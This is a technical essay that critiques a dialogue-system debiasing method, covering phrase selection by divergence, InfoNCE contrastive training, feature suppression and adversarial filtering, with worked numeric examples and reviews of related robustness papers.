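Yang and colleagues object that their mutual-information score considers only the presence of a trigram. Their third score also uses the instances without it. Let *P* be the distribution of entities in instances that contain the trigram, *Q* the distribution in instances that don't, and *M* the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P;Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

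It is 0 if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693, if they have no entity in common. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Collect every distinct trigram in the training inputs.
2. For each trigram, divide the instances into those that contain it and those that don't, and tally the entities in each group.
3. Turn the tallies into *P* and *Q* and compute the divergence.
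4. Rank the trigrams and keep the top 10%.

### A worked example

Suppose 45 of 100 training instances have the label "cambridge", a skew close to what Qian and colleagues measured for train destinations. All other labels count as a single label to keep the arithmetic simple. "I need to" occurs in 40 instances, 30 of them labeled "cambridge". "Arrive in cambridge" occurs in 20, all labeled "cambridge".

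For "I need to", the mutual-information term is 0.30 × ln(0.667/0.40), or 0.153. For "arrive in cambridge" it is 0.20 × ln(0.444/0.20), or 0.160. (Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats.)

The divergence compares the distribution of labels with and without a phrase. The label "cambridge" has a 75% share when "I need to" is present and 25% (15 of 60) when it is absent. For "arrive in cambridge", the shares are 100% and 31% (25 of 80). The table also includes a third phrase that occurs only once, in an instance labeled "cambridge".

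| Phrase | Instances | Of these, "cambridge" | Mutual-information term | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I need to" | 40 | 30 | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| "arrive in cambridge" | 20 | 20 | 0.160 | 0.333 |
| A phrase that occurs once | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.247 |

Ranking by frequency puts "I need to" first. Ranking by mutual information puts the two main phrases almost level, and their order would reverse if 31 instead of 30 of the "I need to" instances were "cambridge". Ranking by divergence puts "arrive in cambridge" far ahead, so the model would first be made to ignore the phrase that states where the user wants to go.

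A separate problem is that rare phrases can score high. In the third row, a phrase that occurs once scores almost twice as high as "I need to", because the divergence gives *P* and *Q* equal weight however few instances each is based on. The phrase would score the maximum of 0.693 if its single instance had an entity that occurred nowhere else. The algorithm sets no minimum count, so the top tenth could contain many rare phrases, such as ones that include the name of a seldom-mentioned hotel.

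Weighting *P* and *Q* by their numbers of instances would correct this and give the full mutual information between the entity and the trigram's presence or absence. The objection about absence therefore applies only to the single term, not to mutual information itself. The meaningful phrase, "arrive in cambridge", still scores higher on this measure than "I need to" (0.191 versus 0.126), because words that state the answer usually predict it well.

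### Does predicting the answer make a phrase spurious?

Yang and colleagues want to remove high-divergence trigrams because these are "highly informative" about the entities. This treats any phrase that predicts the label as a spurious cue.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend a strong version of that view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in tasks meant to test language understanding, every correlation between the label and a simple feature, such as a single word, is spurious. "Amazing" often occurs in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader judges the sentence by how its words combine. In an ideal dataset, which they call a competency problem, no single word makes one label more likely than another.

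They measure departures from this ideal with a standard statistical test. If a feature occurs *n* times, a share *p̂* of these occurrences have the label, and *p*₀ is the share to expect from an uninformative feature, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With *p*₀ = 0.45, "I need to" scores 3.8, "arrive in cambridge" scores 4.9, and the phrase that occurs once scores 1.1. The test avoids the problem with rare phrases, but it ranks the user's request as more suspicious than the stock phrase.

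Gardner and colleagues would not necessarily want a booking system to ignore the request. They accept that a system built to classify reviews accurately can benefit from "amazing", and object only to treating its use of the word as evidence that a machine understands language. They also make an exception for features that nearly determine the answer. In a dataset about whether a phrase attaches to a verb or a noun, they don't count the combination of "have" and "of" as a flaw, because "of" almost never attaches to "have". A phrase that names the destination nearly fits this exception, but a user might write "my friends will arrive in Cambridge, but I'm going to Ely".

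*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) extends the argument from single words to longer phrases. Its toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the four pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". If single words are suspect, then so are longer phrases, including trigrams. But Schwartz and Stanovsky also point out that balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would leave nothing to learn from. Anyone who treats prediction as the mark of a spurious cue therefore has to choose a maximum phrase length to balance, and the correlations don't determine what that length should be.

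*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) adds a causal condition. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review if the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

A simple probability model shows how the first correlation arises. Suppose half of all reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi. A review is about pizza and positive with probability (1 + *α*)/4, and about pizza and negative with probability (1 − *α*)/4, so a pizza review is positive with probability (1 + *α*)/2. If *α* is 0.5, "pizza" predicts a positive review 75% of the time, as well as "I need to" predicts "cambridge" in the worked example, although the food has no effect on the sentiment. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, *α* would be negative and the prediction would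 be wrong more often than right.

For Eisenstein, a feature is therefore a spurious cue in the causal sense only if it correlates with the label and the label stays the same when the feature changes. Replacing "I need to" with "I'd like to" doesn't change the user's destination, but replacing "arrive in cambridge" with "arrive in ely" does. Mutual information and divergence test only for correlation, and frequency doesn't test even for that. Checking whether the label should change requires knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires it too.

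### Cues that are necessary but not sufficient

Many phrases in a request are neither irrelevant nor enough to determine the answer. "In the centre" narrows the choice of hotels, but the price and the number of stars matter too. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such cases with two probabilities. Let *f* be the feature, *c* the rest of the input and *y* the label, and let the sign ¬ mean "a different one". Write $Y_{f}$ for the label that the example would have with the feature, and $Y_{\neg f}$ for the label it would have with a different feature in its place. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

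$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{\neg f} \neq y \mid f, c, y)$$

$$\text{PS} = P(Y_{f} = y \mid \neg f, c, \neg y)$$

PN is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. PS is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce this label. Both are averaged over contexts.

PN and PS are both close to zero for "I need to" and "cambridge", as they are for a director's name in a film review. Both are high for "arrive in cambridge". For "in the centre" and the name of a central hotel, PN is high and PS is low. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes "in the centre" a spurious cue, but they stress that even an ideal model has to use such cues, though it shouldn't rely on them alone.

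Removing a necessary cue can therefore reduce accuracy. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the inference dataset MNLI, then removed one feature at a time from its internal representations. One feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had added to some examples, and removing it barely affected accuracy. The other was word overlap between the two sentences, which often matters for whether one implies the other. As they removed this information, accuracy fell sharply on the examples most affected. Yang and colleagues' contrastive training changes representations differently, but if it taught BERT to ignore "in the centre", it would probably reduce accuracy in a similar way.

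A more recent method runs the same risk. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) find the words that contribute most to a model's prediction, mask them, and train the model to give similar predictions with and without them. They warn that in a film review this could hide "excellent", a word the model ought to use. They therefore also tried masking the words only some of the time, more often when a second model could confidently predict the label from those words alone.

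Ordinary BERT scored 55.1% on a fact-checking test designed to defeat shortcuts. Masking the words every time did not change the score, while masking them some of the time raised it to 59.2%. The method reduces the damage to useful words but does not identify them. For example, "excellent" on its own also allows a confident prediction, so the method would still mask it often.

### What can be said for removing predictive phrases

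Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. Their debiased models score somewhat lower on the ordinary test set, which they attribute mainly to useful information lost with the discarded phrases. They leave open how to choose the right words to remove. They checked by hand how many of the frequent phrases carry meaning, but they report no such check for the phrases selected by mutual information or divergence. Divergence did best in their robustness tests, so its list was useful for training, but this doesn't show that the phrases on it were shortcuts.

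The criterion is still a reasonable first filter, because a phrase that predicts nothing can't support a shortcut. The search is also automatic, so it can find phrases that someone writing a list by hand might not think of.

Removing a meaningful phrase may also do less harm than it seems. The deletions apply only to the contrastive stage, and BERT afterwards learns to predict entities from complete inputs, so it could relearn what "arrive in cambridge" means. The user may also have mentioned Cambridge elsewhere in the conversation. A model trained without one exact phrase may learn to use these other mentions, which would help it with users who word the request differently. The method would then make the model more robust even though the removed phrase was never a shortcut, so a better score on reworded requests would not confirm that the phrase was one.

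A simple safeguard would be to exempt trigrams that contain a database value. MultiWOZ already labels the values that users ask for, so a program could keep "arrive in cambridge" and "in the centre" off the list. This safeguard would not protect phrases like "I don't care", which contain no value but can still change what the system should offer.

Another option is to keep the phrase and break its link with the label. Román Jaimes took SNLI examples that contained suspect phrases and had a language model rewrite the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis with the phrase unchanged. The phrase then occurred equally often with two conflicting labels. After training on a mixture of original and rewritten examples, a small model answered both versions correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The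 same process produced the training and test pairs, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that style of rewriting.

In dialogue, this would mean keeping "I need to" and changing the destination in both the request and the reply. The model would still receive every word the user wrote, but the opening phrase would no longer make Cambridge a more likely destination.

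## How contrastive training makes an encoder ignore a phrase

Yang and colleagues use contrastive training to make the encoder give each input and its shortened copy nearly the same vector. The layer that picks the entity receives only this vector, so if the two vectors are equal, a phrase deleted from the copy, such as "I need to", can no longer affect the choice.

An encoder could give the two versions of an input equal vectors by giving every input the same vector. It would then be useless, because its vectors would not distinguish a request for a hotel from a request for a train. The training objective therefore has to bring the vectors of the two versions together and keep the vectors of different inputs apart.

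### The InfoNCE loss

InfoNCE, the contrastive loss in this system, turns training into a matching task. The encoder receives a batch of *B* full inputs and their *B* reduced versions, and has to match each full input with its own reduced version. For full input number *i*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\, h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\, h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

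- *hᵢ* is BERT's vector for the full input, and *hᵢ*⁺ is its vector for the reduced version. Together they form the positive pair.
- *hⱼ*⁺ is the vector for the reduced version of input *j*. The sum covers the whole batch, so it includes the right partner and *B* − 1 wrong candidates, called negatives.
- sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.
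- *τ*, the temperature, is a positive number that researchers usually fix before training. A small *τ* magnifies differences in similarity.

The fraction is the probability that a softmax over the similarities gives to the right partner. A probability of 1 makes the loss zero. Splitting the logarithm separates the loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{\text{sim}(h_i, h_i^+)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\, h_j^+)/\tau}$$

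Lowering the first part pulls the positive pair together. Lowering the second pushes the full input away from the other members of the batch.

Suppose a batch has three inputs, and one full input has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.3 and 0.2 with the other two candidates. At a temperature of 0.1, the partner's probability is 99.1% and the loss is about 0.009, so the encoder has little left to learn from this input. At a temperature of 0.5, with the same similarities, the partner's probability is only 59.9% and the loss is 0.51.

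The temperature also determines how strongly training pushes on each negative relative to the others, because the push is proportional to the negative's softmax probability. At a temperature of 0.1, the candidate with similarity 0.3 is pushed 2.7 times as strongly as the one with 0.2, but at 0.5 it is pushed only 1.2 times as strongly. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the wrong candidates that are hardest to tell from the right one.

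The same numbers show why a deleted phrase loses its influence. Let the reduced input have a vector *c* of length 1 and the full input have the vector *c* + 0.75*u*, where *u* also has length 1 and represents the stock phrase. If *u* is at right angles to the vectors of all the reduced inputs, the cosine between the full input and its reduced partner is 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.8. The phrase lowers the full input's similarities to the other reduced inputs by the same factor, from 0.375 and 0.25 to 0.3 and 0.2.

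If the encoder drops *u*, the similarities become 1, 0.375 and 0.25, and the loss at a temperature of 0.5 falls from 0.51 to 0.41. Representing the phrase only raises the loss, because none of the candidates contains it.

The right-angle assumption fails if BERT can predict the deleted phrase from the surrounding words. A conversation that opens with "find a moderately priced hotel" has probably lost an "I need to" or an "I'd like to". An encoder that predicts the missing phrase can represent it in both vectors, and the loss will not penalise this.

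### From matched pairs to entity prediction

Yang and colleagues train the entity predictor in three steps:

1. They make a shortened copy of each training input.
2. They train BERT with the InfoNCE loss for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and keep the version with the lowest loss on validation data.
3. They add a linear layer and fine-tune the model to predict entities from full inputs. The loss at this step is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right entity.

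The matching task itself uses no entity labels. The labels affect it only when phrases are chosen using mutual information or divergence.

The study doesn't report the temperature, which can determine which features an encoder learns. Yang and colleagues tried batch sizes from 2 to 32. With a batch of two, each input has only one negative, so the matching task is much easier. In the example with a temperature of 0.5, removing the candidate with similarity 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.31 without any change in the encoder. If they compared batch sizes by this loss, the comparison unfairly favored small batches.

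The undebiased model's BERT learns to predict hidden words instead of doing this matching task. Yang and colleagues included this training because 20 epochs on conversations about hotels and trains might improve entity prediction just by making BERT familiar with such text. If both models are trained on the same text, a difference between them is more likely to come from the contrastive objective.

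In masked-word training, BERT has to fill gaps like the one in "I need ___ find a hotel", so it learns the same stock phrases that contrastive training teaches it to ignore. This could make the undebiased model more sensitive to those phrases and account for part of the difference between the two models. A third model, fine-tuned for entity prediction without either kind of preparation, would show how large this part is.

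Contrastive training with randomly chosen deletions would be another useful comparison. It would teach BERT to cope with missing words in general, which could help in a robustness test that deletes words from the user's messages. Without this control, the scores do not show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right phrases.

### Near-identical inputs in one batch

Each word of a reply is a separate training instance, so many inputs are almost the same. For the reply "[hotel_name] is in the [hotel_area]", one input ends with "is in" and the next with "is in the", and both have the same dialogue history before the reply. If both inputs are in the same batch, the reduced version of each is a negative for the other.

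Adding a fourth candidate of this kind, with a similarity of 0.79, to the example's three-input batch raises the loss from 0.009 to 0.65 at a temperature of 0.1. The new candidate receives 99% of the push on the negatives. BERT can lower the loss only by separating two inputs that differ in one word.

This separation is sometimes useful. The right label is "no entity" after "is in" and "centre" after "is in the", so the correct prediction depends on how far the reply has got. But most neighbouring positions both have the label "no entity", and telling them apart does not help. The inputs at neighbouring positions contain the same user request, so the request cannot help with the matching. Contrastive training therefore pushes BERT to represent the last words of the reply at the expense of the request.

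How often a batch contains two inputs from the same reply depends on how the program fills its batches, which Yang and colleagues do not describe. With half a million training instances, replies of 12 words and randomly drawn batches of 32, only about 1% of batches would contain such a pair. If the program read the instances in their original order, nearly every batch would contain one.

Random batches do not prevent a similar problem between conversations. MultiWOZ users choose from a short list of requirements, so two people in one batch may both want a cheap hotel in the centre. Their requests should have similar representations, but the loss counts them as a mismatch and pushes their representations apart. To tell them apart, BERT has to rely on incidental differences, such as wording or a name mentioned earlier.

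### Why a low loss can hide missing information

An encoder can match partners perfectly without representing everything in the input. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied this problem, which they call feature suppression. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its vectors is the same for every value of the feature. It distinguishes the feature if inputs with different values always have vectors in separate regions.

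Under idealised conditions, an encoder can provably reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether it suppresses a given feature or distinguishes it. The proof assumes independent, evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of negatives. The loss then depends only on how close together the encoder places positive pairs and how evenly it spreads the vectors over a sphere.

Suppose, as a rough picture, that each request has a city and a price, and that either feature could fill the sphere evenly. An encoder that represents only the city, or only the price, gives partners the same vector and spreads the inputs evenly. Either encoder therefore reaches the same low loss, although it ignores the other half of the request.

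To see whether real encoders behave this way, Robinson and colleagues used images whose features they knew. In one dataset, Trifeature, each object has one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. The other dataset has handwritten digits pasted over photographs of objects. They trained 33 encoders on the first dataset and 7 on the second, with different settings. They measured what each encoder had retained by training a linear classifier to predict each feature from the encoder's vectors.

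Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to represent colour and digits better, but shape, texture and the photographed objects worse, probably because colour and digits are easier to extract and are enough to match most pairs. This casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' decision to keep the version of BERT with the lowest validation loss. That version matches inputs best, but it may not contain the most information about the user's request.

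Making the matching task harder, by lowering the temperature or choosing negatives similar to the input, led the encoders to represent shape and texture better and colour worse. Robinson and colleagues also explained this trade-off mathematically. They showed that, under the same idealised conditions, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses any feature shared by an input, its partner and all its negatives. This applies to two positions in the same reply, because they share the user's request.

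Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the task harder without choosing different examples. It lowers the similarity of the right partner by a small amount *ε* and raises that of every negative by the same amount. With *s*⁺ for the partner's similarity and *sⱼ*⁻ for that of negative *j*, the modified loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{(s_j^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

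With *ε* = 0.1, the similarities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss rises from 0.009 to 0.066, so training still pushes the encoder to learn further differences. Training averages the modified and ordinary losses to keep the features that already work.

On Trifeature, this improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gain on more realistic images was small. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%.

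Later results show that some training methods suppress features more than others. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, combined small photographs with handwritten digits and trained encoders with two contrastive methods. With SimCLR, a linear classifier recovered the digit 99% of the time but the category of the photograph only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten categories. With MoCo-v2, the figures were 98% and 77%.

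Zhang and colleagues object that remedies like implicit feature modification do not guarantee that an encoder keeps what it has already learned. Their method trains several encoders in turn. After each stage, it groups the inputs by their vectors, and in the next stage it draws each input's negatives only from that input's group. Members of a group share the features learned so far, so the next encoder has to learn new ones to tell them apart. The final representation joins the vectors from all stages.

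They also applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tested it on visual details such as the direction an animal faces. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. The drawbacks are a separate round of training for each stage and a longer final vector.

### What happens to deleted and remaining words

The InfoNCE loss works largely as intended when words are deleted. It directly rewards BERT for ignoring those words, unless BERT can infer them from the rest of the input. The reward is the same whether the words are a stock phrase or part of the request.

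The loss protects the remaining words much less than it might seem to. BERT has to retain enough of them to identify the right partner in the batch, but not necessarily the ones that determine the right entity. In a batch of 32 conversations, a restaurant's name or a booking reference from an earlier turn may be enough, so "moderately priced" could disappear from the vector without raising the loss. The image experiments make this plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not test which parts of the request their encoder represents.

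The remaining words can also contain a shortcut. A suspect phrase that narrowly misses the list stays in both versions of the input. The phrase then helps BERT match the two versions, and contrastive training can make the encoder more sensitive to it. Topic was such a cue for Kim and Kim's dense retriever.

Fine-tuning on complete inputs can restore BERT's use of helpful words, but it can also lead BERT to rely on "I need to" again if the phrase still predicts "Cambridge" in the training data. The contrastive stage changes the weights that fine-tuning starts from, but nothing in the later loss keeps the weights close to that starting point.

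When Yang and colleagues add adversarial filtering, they freeze BERT and train only a new linear layer on the remaining examples. Freezing BERT prevents it from relearning the shortcut at that stage, but the linear layer cannot recover any part of the request that the vector no longer contains.

### Better partners and harder negatives

Other researchers have kept contrastive learning but changed the pairs. In *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each consist of two entities and the relation between them. They argue that other members of a batch make poor negatives because they are merely irrelevant. An encoder can tell a conversation about one film from a conversation about music without learning that the film's title matters.

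They use a paraphrase of the conversation as the positive partner. They trained the paraphrasing model on 6.5 million sentence pairs with the same entities in both sentences, and marked the entities so that the model would keep them unchanged. They also removed up to 15% of the relevant facts from the knowledge graph to prepare the system for incomplete data.

To make a negative, each entity in the conversation was given a 30% chance of being changed. In 80% of these changes, the entity was replaced with another of the same type. In the rest, it was deleted or replaced with one of a different type. Because the partner rewords the conversation but keeps its entities, and the negative changes only the entities, the encoder has to treat "Leonardo" in "Do you know Leonardo?" as important and the phrasing around it as unimportant.

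Wang and colleagues made the same changes in the knowledge graph so that the model could not detect a negative just by noticing a mismatch between the conversation and the graph. But their contrastive loss, as written, compares only the conversation vectors, which the encoder computes without the graph, so changing the graph should not affect the loss.

The table shows the two systems' BLEU-1 scores, which measure single-word overlap, on DuConv, a Chinese dataset of conversations about films. Both systems have the same architecture, but only the second was trained with the paraphrases and the contrastive loss.

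| Noise in the test data | Ordinary training | With paraphrases and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.91 | 40.10 |
| 30% of words deleted | 34.10 | 36.03 |
| 30% of earlier utterances deleted | 34.03 | 35.10 |
| Conversation paraphrased | 33.29 | 35.33 |
| Realistic noise added by ChatGPT | 31.58 | 34.07 |
| 30% of entities deleted from the graph | 32.91 | 37.42 |
| 30% of entities replaced in the graph | 31.77 | 36.11 |

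The second system scores higher throughout, but noise in the conversation still lowers its score by four to six points. Deleting earlier utterances lowers its score slightly more than the other system's. The clearest gains are on damaged knowledge graphs, though these gains may come more from the training examples with missing facts than from the contrastive loss.

A further comparison, on noise-free conversations about music, tested the paraphrases and the contrastive loss separately. The baseline scored 34.21. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples raised this to 36.02, adding only the contrastive loss raised it to 36.59, and combining them raised it to 39.39. Extra training data therefore accounts for part of the improvement. In another test, paraphrases worked better as partners than copies with words randomly masked or swapped. This is some evidence against making partners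 by deletion, although random deletion is cruder than deleting selected phrases.

In *Mitigating Contradictions in Dialogue Based on Contrastive Learning*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2022) found a similar weakness in random negatives. They wanted to stop the chatbot BlenderBot from contradicting earlier parts of a conversation. In one example, its vectors for a suitable reply and a contradictory one had a similarity of 0.93. Since the chatbot had learned only from good replies, its training had done little to separate the two.

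Li and colleagues use a conversation and the right reply to it as a positive pair. To produce a hard negative, a small network adds noise to the conversation's vector, and the chatbot writes a reply from the altered vector. A separate inference model estimates how strongly this reply contradicts the conversation, and the network learns to add noise that produces stronger contradictions. The researchers also create another positive example by changing the conversation's vector slightly while keeping the predicted reply nearly the same.

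BlenderBot was tested on conversations that people had written to contain a contradiction. According to an automatic detector, 42.2% of its replies contradicted the conversation. Contrastive training with ordinary batch negatives lowered this only to 40.8%. Adding the hard negatives lowered it to 38.5%, and adding the extra positives as well lowered it to 34.9%.

The detector was about 92% accurate on its own test data, so small differences may not be reliable. Human judges also preferred the new system, but by less than one might expect from these numbers. They rated it better than BlenderBot in 25% of comparisons, worse in 9%, and no different in the rest.

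In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) made negatives for sentence classification by rewriting a sentence so that its correct label changed. GPT-4o-mini can, for example, turn a positive review into a negative one with few other changes. For the positive partner, they masked words from parts of speech that seemed irrelevant to the label. They judged relevance by removing one part of speech at a time and measuring how much an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell. This test can go wrong, because a classifier that relies on a spurious cue will also lose accuracy when the cue is removed.

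The method uses a triplet loss instead of InfoNCE. If *d*⁺ is the distance from a sentence to its masked version, *d*⁻ is the distance to the rewritten one and *m* is a fixed margin, the loss for a single sentence is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; d^+ - d^- + m)$$

The loss is zero once the rewritten sentence is farther away than the masked one by at least the margin. Training combines this loss with the ordinary classification loss.

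Bae and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. Average accuracy rose from 88.2% to 93.1% on six sentiment test sets and from 76.2% to 79.6% on four natural language inference test sets. The largest gain was in detecting sexism, where accuracy on sentences that people had minimally edited to reverse the label rose from 49.2% to 88.5%. Ordinary training on similar human-written edits reached 91.8%.

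Two other contrastive methods did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the edited sexism sentences. One, which pulls together all sentences with the same label, scored 22.6%. The other, which masks the words that most affect a sentence's label and uses the masked sentence as a negative, scored 37.7%. A contrastive loss can therefore make a model less robust if the pairs do not separate the right features.

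The choice of positive partner mattered less on new data. When Bae and colleagues replaced their masked sentences with copies altered by random synonym changes, insertions, deletions and swaps, out-of-distribution accuracy fell by only about 0.7 points in both sentiment and inference. The lack of a random-deletion control for MultiWOZ therefore matters more, because carefully chosen deletions may add little to random ones.

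In a booking dialogue, a similar negative for "I need to find a cheap hotel" would be "I need to find an expensive hotel". Both requests contain the stock phrase, so only the price can separate them. Such negatives would keep the encoder from ignoring the remaining words, which ordinary batch negatives do not reliably do. They would be harder to produce than reversed film reviews, because changing "cheap" to "expensive" also changes which hotels fit, so the system would need the database to find the new answer.

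### Contrasting answers and mixing representations

Developers often adapt large language models by contrasting whole answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. KTO, a related method, trains the model on individual answers marked good or bad. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers and uses no bad ones.

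Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested all three on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They inserted a spurious pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In some datasets, the preferred answers contained a date or a particular word and the rejected ones did not. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test questions for three of the nine patterns, first with 10% of the training examples affected and then with 90%.

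| Pattern in the preferred answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: a particular word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions about a document: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

No method did best on every task. DPO and KTO scored higher on arithmetic, and supervised fine-tuning usually scored higher on questions about documents. Adding more spurious examples often changed little, but supervised fine-tuning collapsed when most of its examples taught it to reply "no answer".

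Shuieh and colleagues suggest that comparing right and wrong answers helps a model distinguish correct reasoning steps. A simpler possibility is that DPO and KTO preserved the models' original abilities because they changed the models less. Both ran for one epoch, compared with three for supervised fine-tuning, and used learning rates four to seven times lower. Scores for the original models would help separate these explanations.

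Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, don't use contrasts. They first train a small model in the ordinary way and sort the training examples by whether it gets them right. The examples it gets right, called majority examples, are likely to contain a shortcut that works. The minority examples, which it gets wrong, often contradict the shortcut.

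The main model then learns from mixed representations. For a majority example with vector *hᵢ*, the method picks a random minority example with the same label and vector *hⱼ*, and uses

$$h = (1-\lambda)\,h_i + \lambda\,h_j$$

with *λ* drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. The majority example always contributes at least half, and the label stays the same. In MultiWOZ, this would mean mixing a conversation in which "I need to" precedes "Cambridge" with one in which "Cambridge" follows a different opening. The destination would be the same in both, but the stock phrase would have less weight.

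On three sentence-pair tasks, this interpolation method raised BERT's average out-of-distribution accuracy from 50.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 87.8% to 87.4%. CNC, a contrastive method, reached 62.9% out of distribution and 85.6% on ordinary test data. Training on the inference dataset MNLI took 5 hours with interpolation and 39 hours with CNC.

Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a separate classifier could extract three known shortcuts, such as word overlap between the two sentences, from the models' vectors. Higher scores mean easier extraction. An ordinary BERT scored 2.9, 2.5 and 2.7; CNC scored 2.8, 2.6 and 2.6; and interpolation scored 2.7, 2.5 and 2.5. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

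Both methods made the model much more accurate on examples where the shortcut fails, although its vectors still contained almost as much information about the shortcut. The final layer had apparently learned to rely on it less. Contrastive training may have a similar effect on MultiWOZ. If so, better scores on altered dialogues would not show that BERT's vectors had lost information about the stock phrases. Trying to extract the deleted phrases from the vectors in the same way, before and after fine-tuning, would test this.

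## How adversarial filtering finds and removes easy examples

Contrastive training changes how BERT represents a conversation, but "cambridge" remains as common in the training data as before. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second remedy, adversarial filtering, which deletes the training examples whose labels simple classifiers can predict. The entity predictor then has to learn from the rest. The filtering is called "adversarial" because it selects data against those classifiers.

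### What makes an example easy

Yang and colleagues describe an easy example as one whose removal does not harm the model. AFLite, the algorithm they adapted, instead measures how often simple classifiers predict an example's label correctly when they haven't trained on that example. The result depends on the family of classifiers and on the representation, meaning the numbers that describe each input.

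Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, showed how much the representation matters. They worked with TruthfulQA, a test of 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. Six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations, let a logistic regression separate true from false answers with an AUC of 0.715. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

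They then ran AFLite on a neural network's text vectors and kept 476 pairs of answers. The six features still gave an AUC of 0.603 on these pairs. When they used the six features to choose which pairs to remove, the AUC fell to 0.528 with the same number of pairs left. The first run had kept many pairs that were easy based on the six features, because they were not among the easiest based on the neural vectors.

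AFLite removes examples that are easy for a classifier, but the ones it keeps may still be easy for people. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) collected sentences in which the reader has to work out what a word refers to. In one, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because it found "them" exciting. AFLite removed this problem, apparently because "loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a classifier can match the sentiment without understanding the scene. It kept a problem in which Robert wakes at nine, Samuel wakes at six, and one of them has less time to get ready for school. Most people would find both problems simple, and people solve 94% of the problems in the dataset.

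An example can also be easy for a legitimate reason. In the inference dataset SNLI, AFLite removed a pair whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles." Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that the method may delete such examples along with those that contain a shortcut.

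Frequent labels tend to be easier to predict because the classifiers have more examples to learn from. Yang and colleagues equate easy examples with those that have frequent labels, but a conversation that leads to a frequent label such as "cambridge" can be hard if it is unusually worded, and a less common entity can be easy to predict if a distinctive phrase nearly always precedes it.

An easy example can have the wrong label. In a test with artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues added features that revealed the class of most points and flipped the labels of some of these points. AFLite removed most of the mislabeled points, presumably because the added features still predicted their labels.

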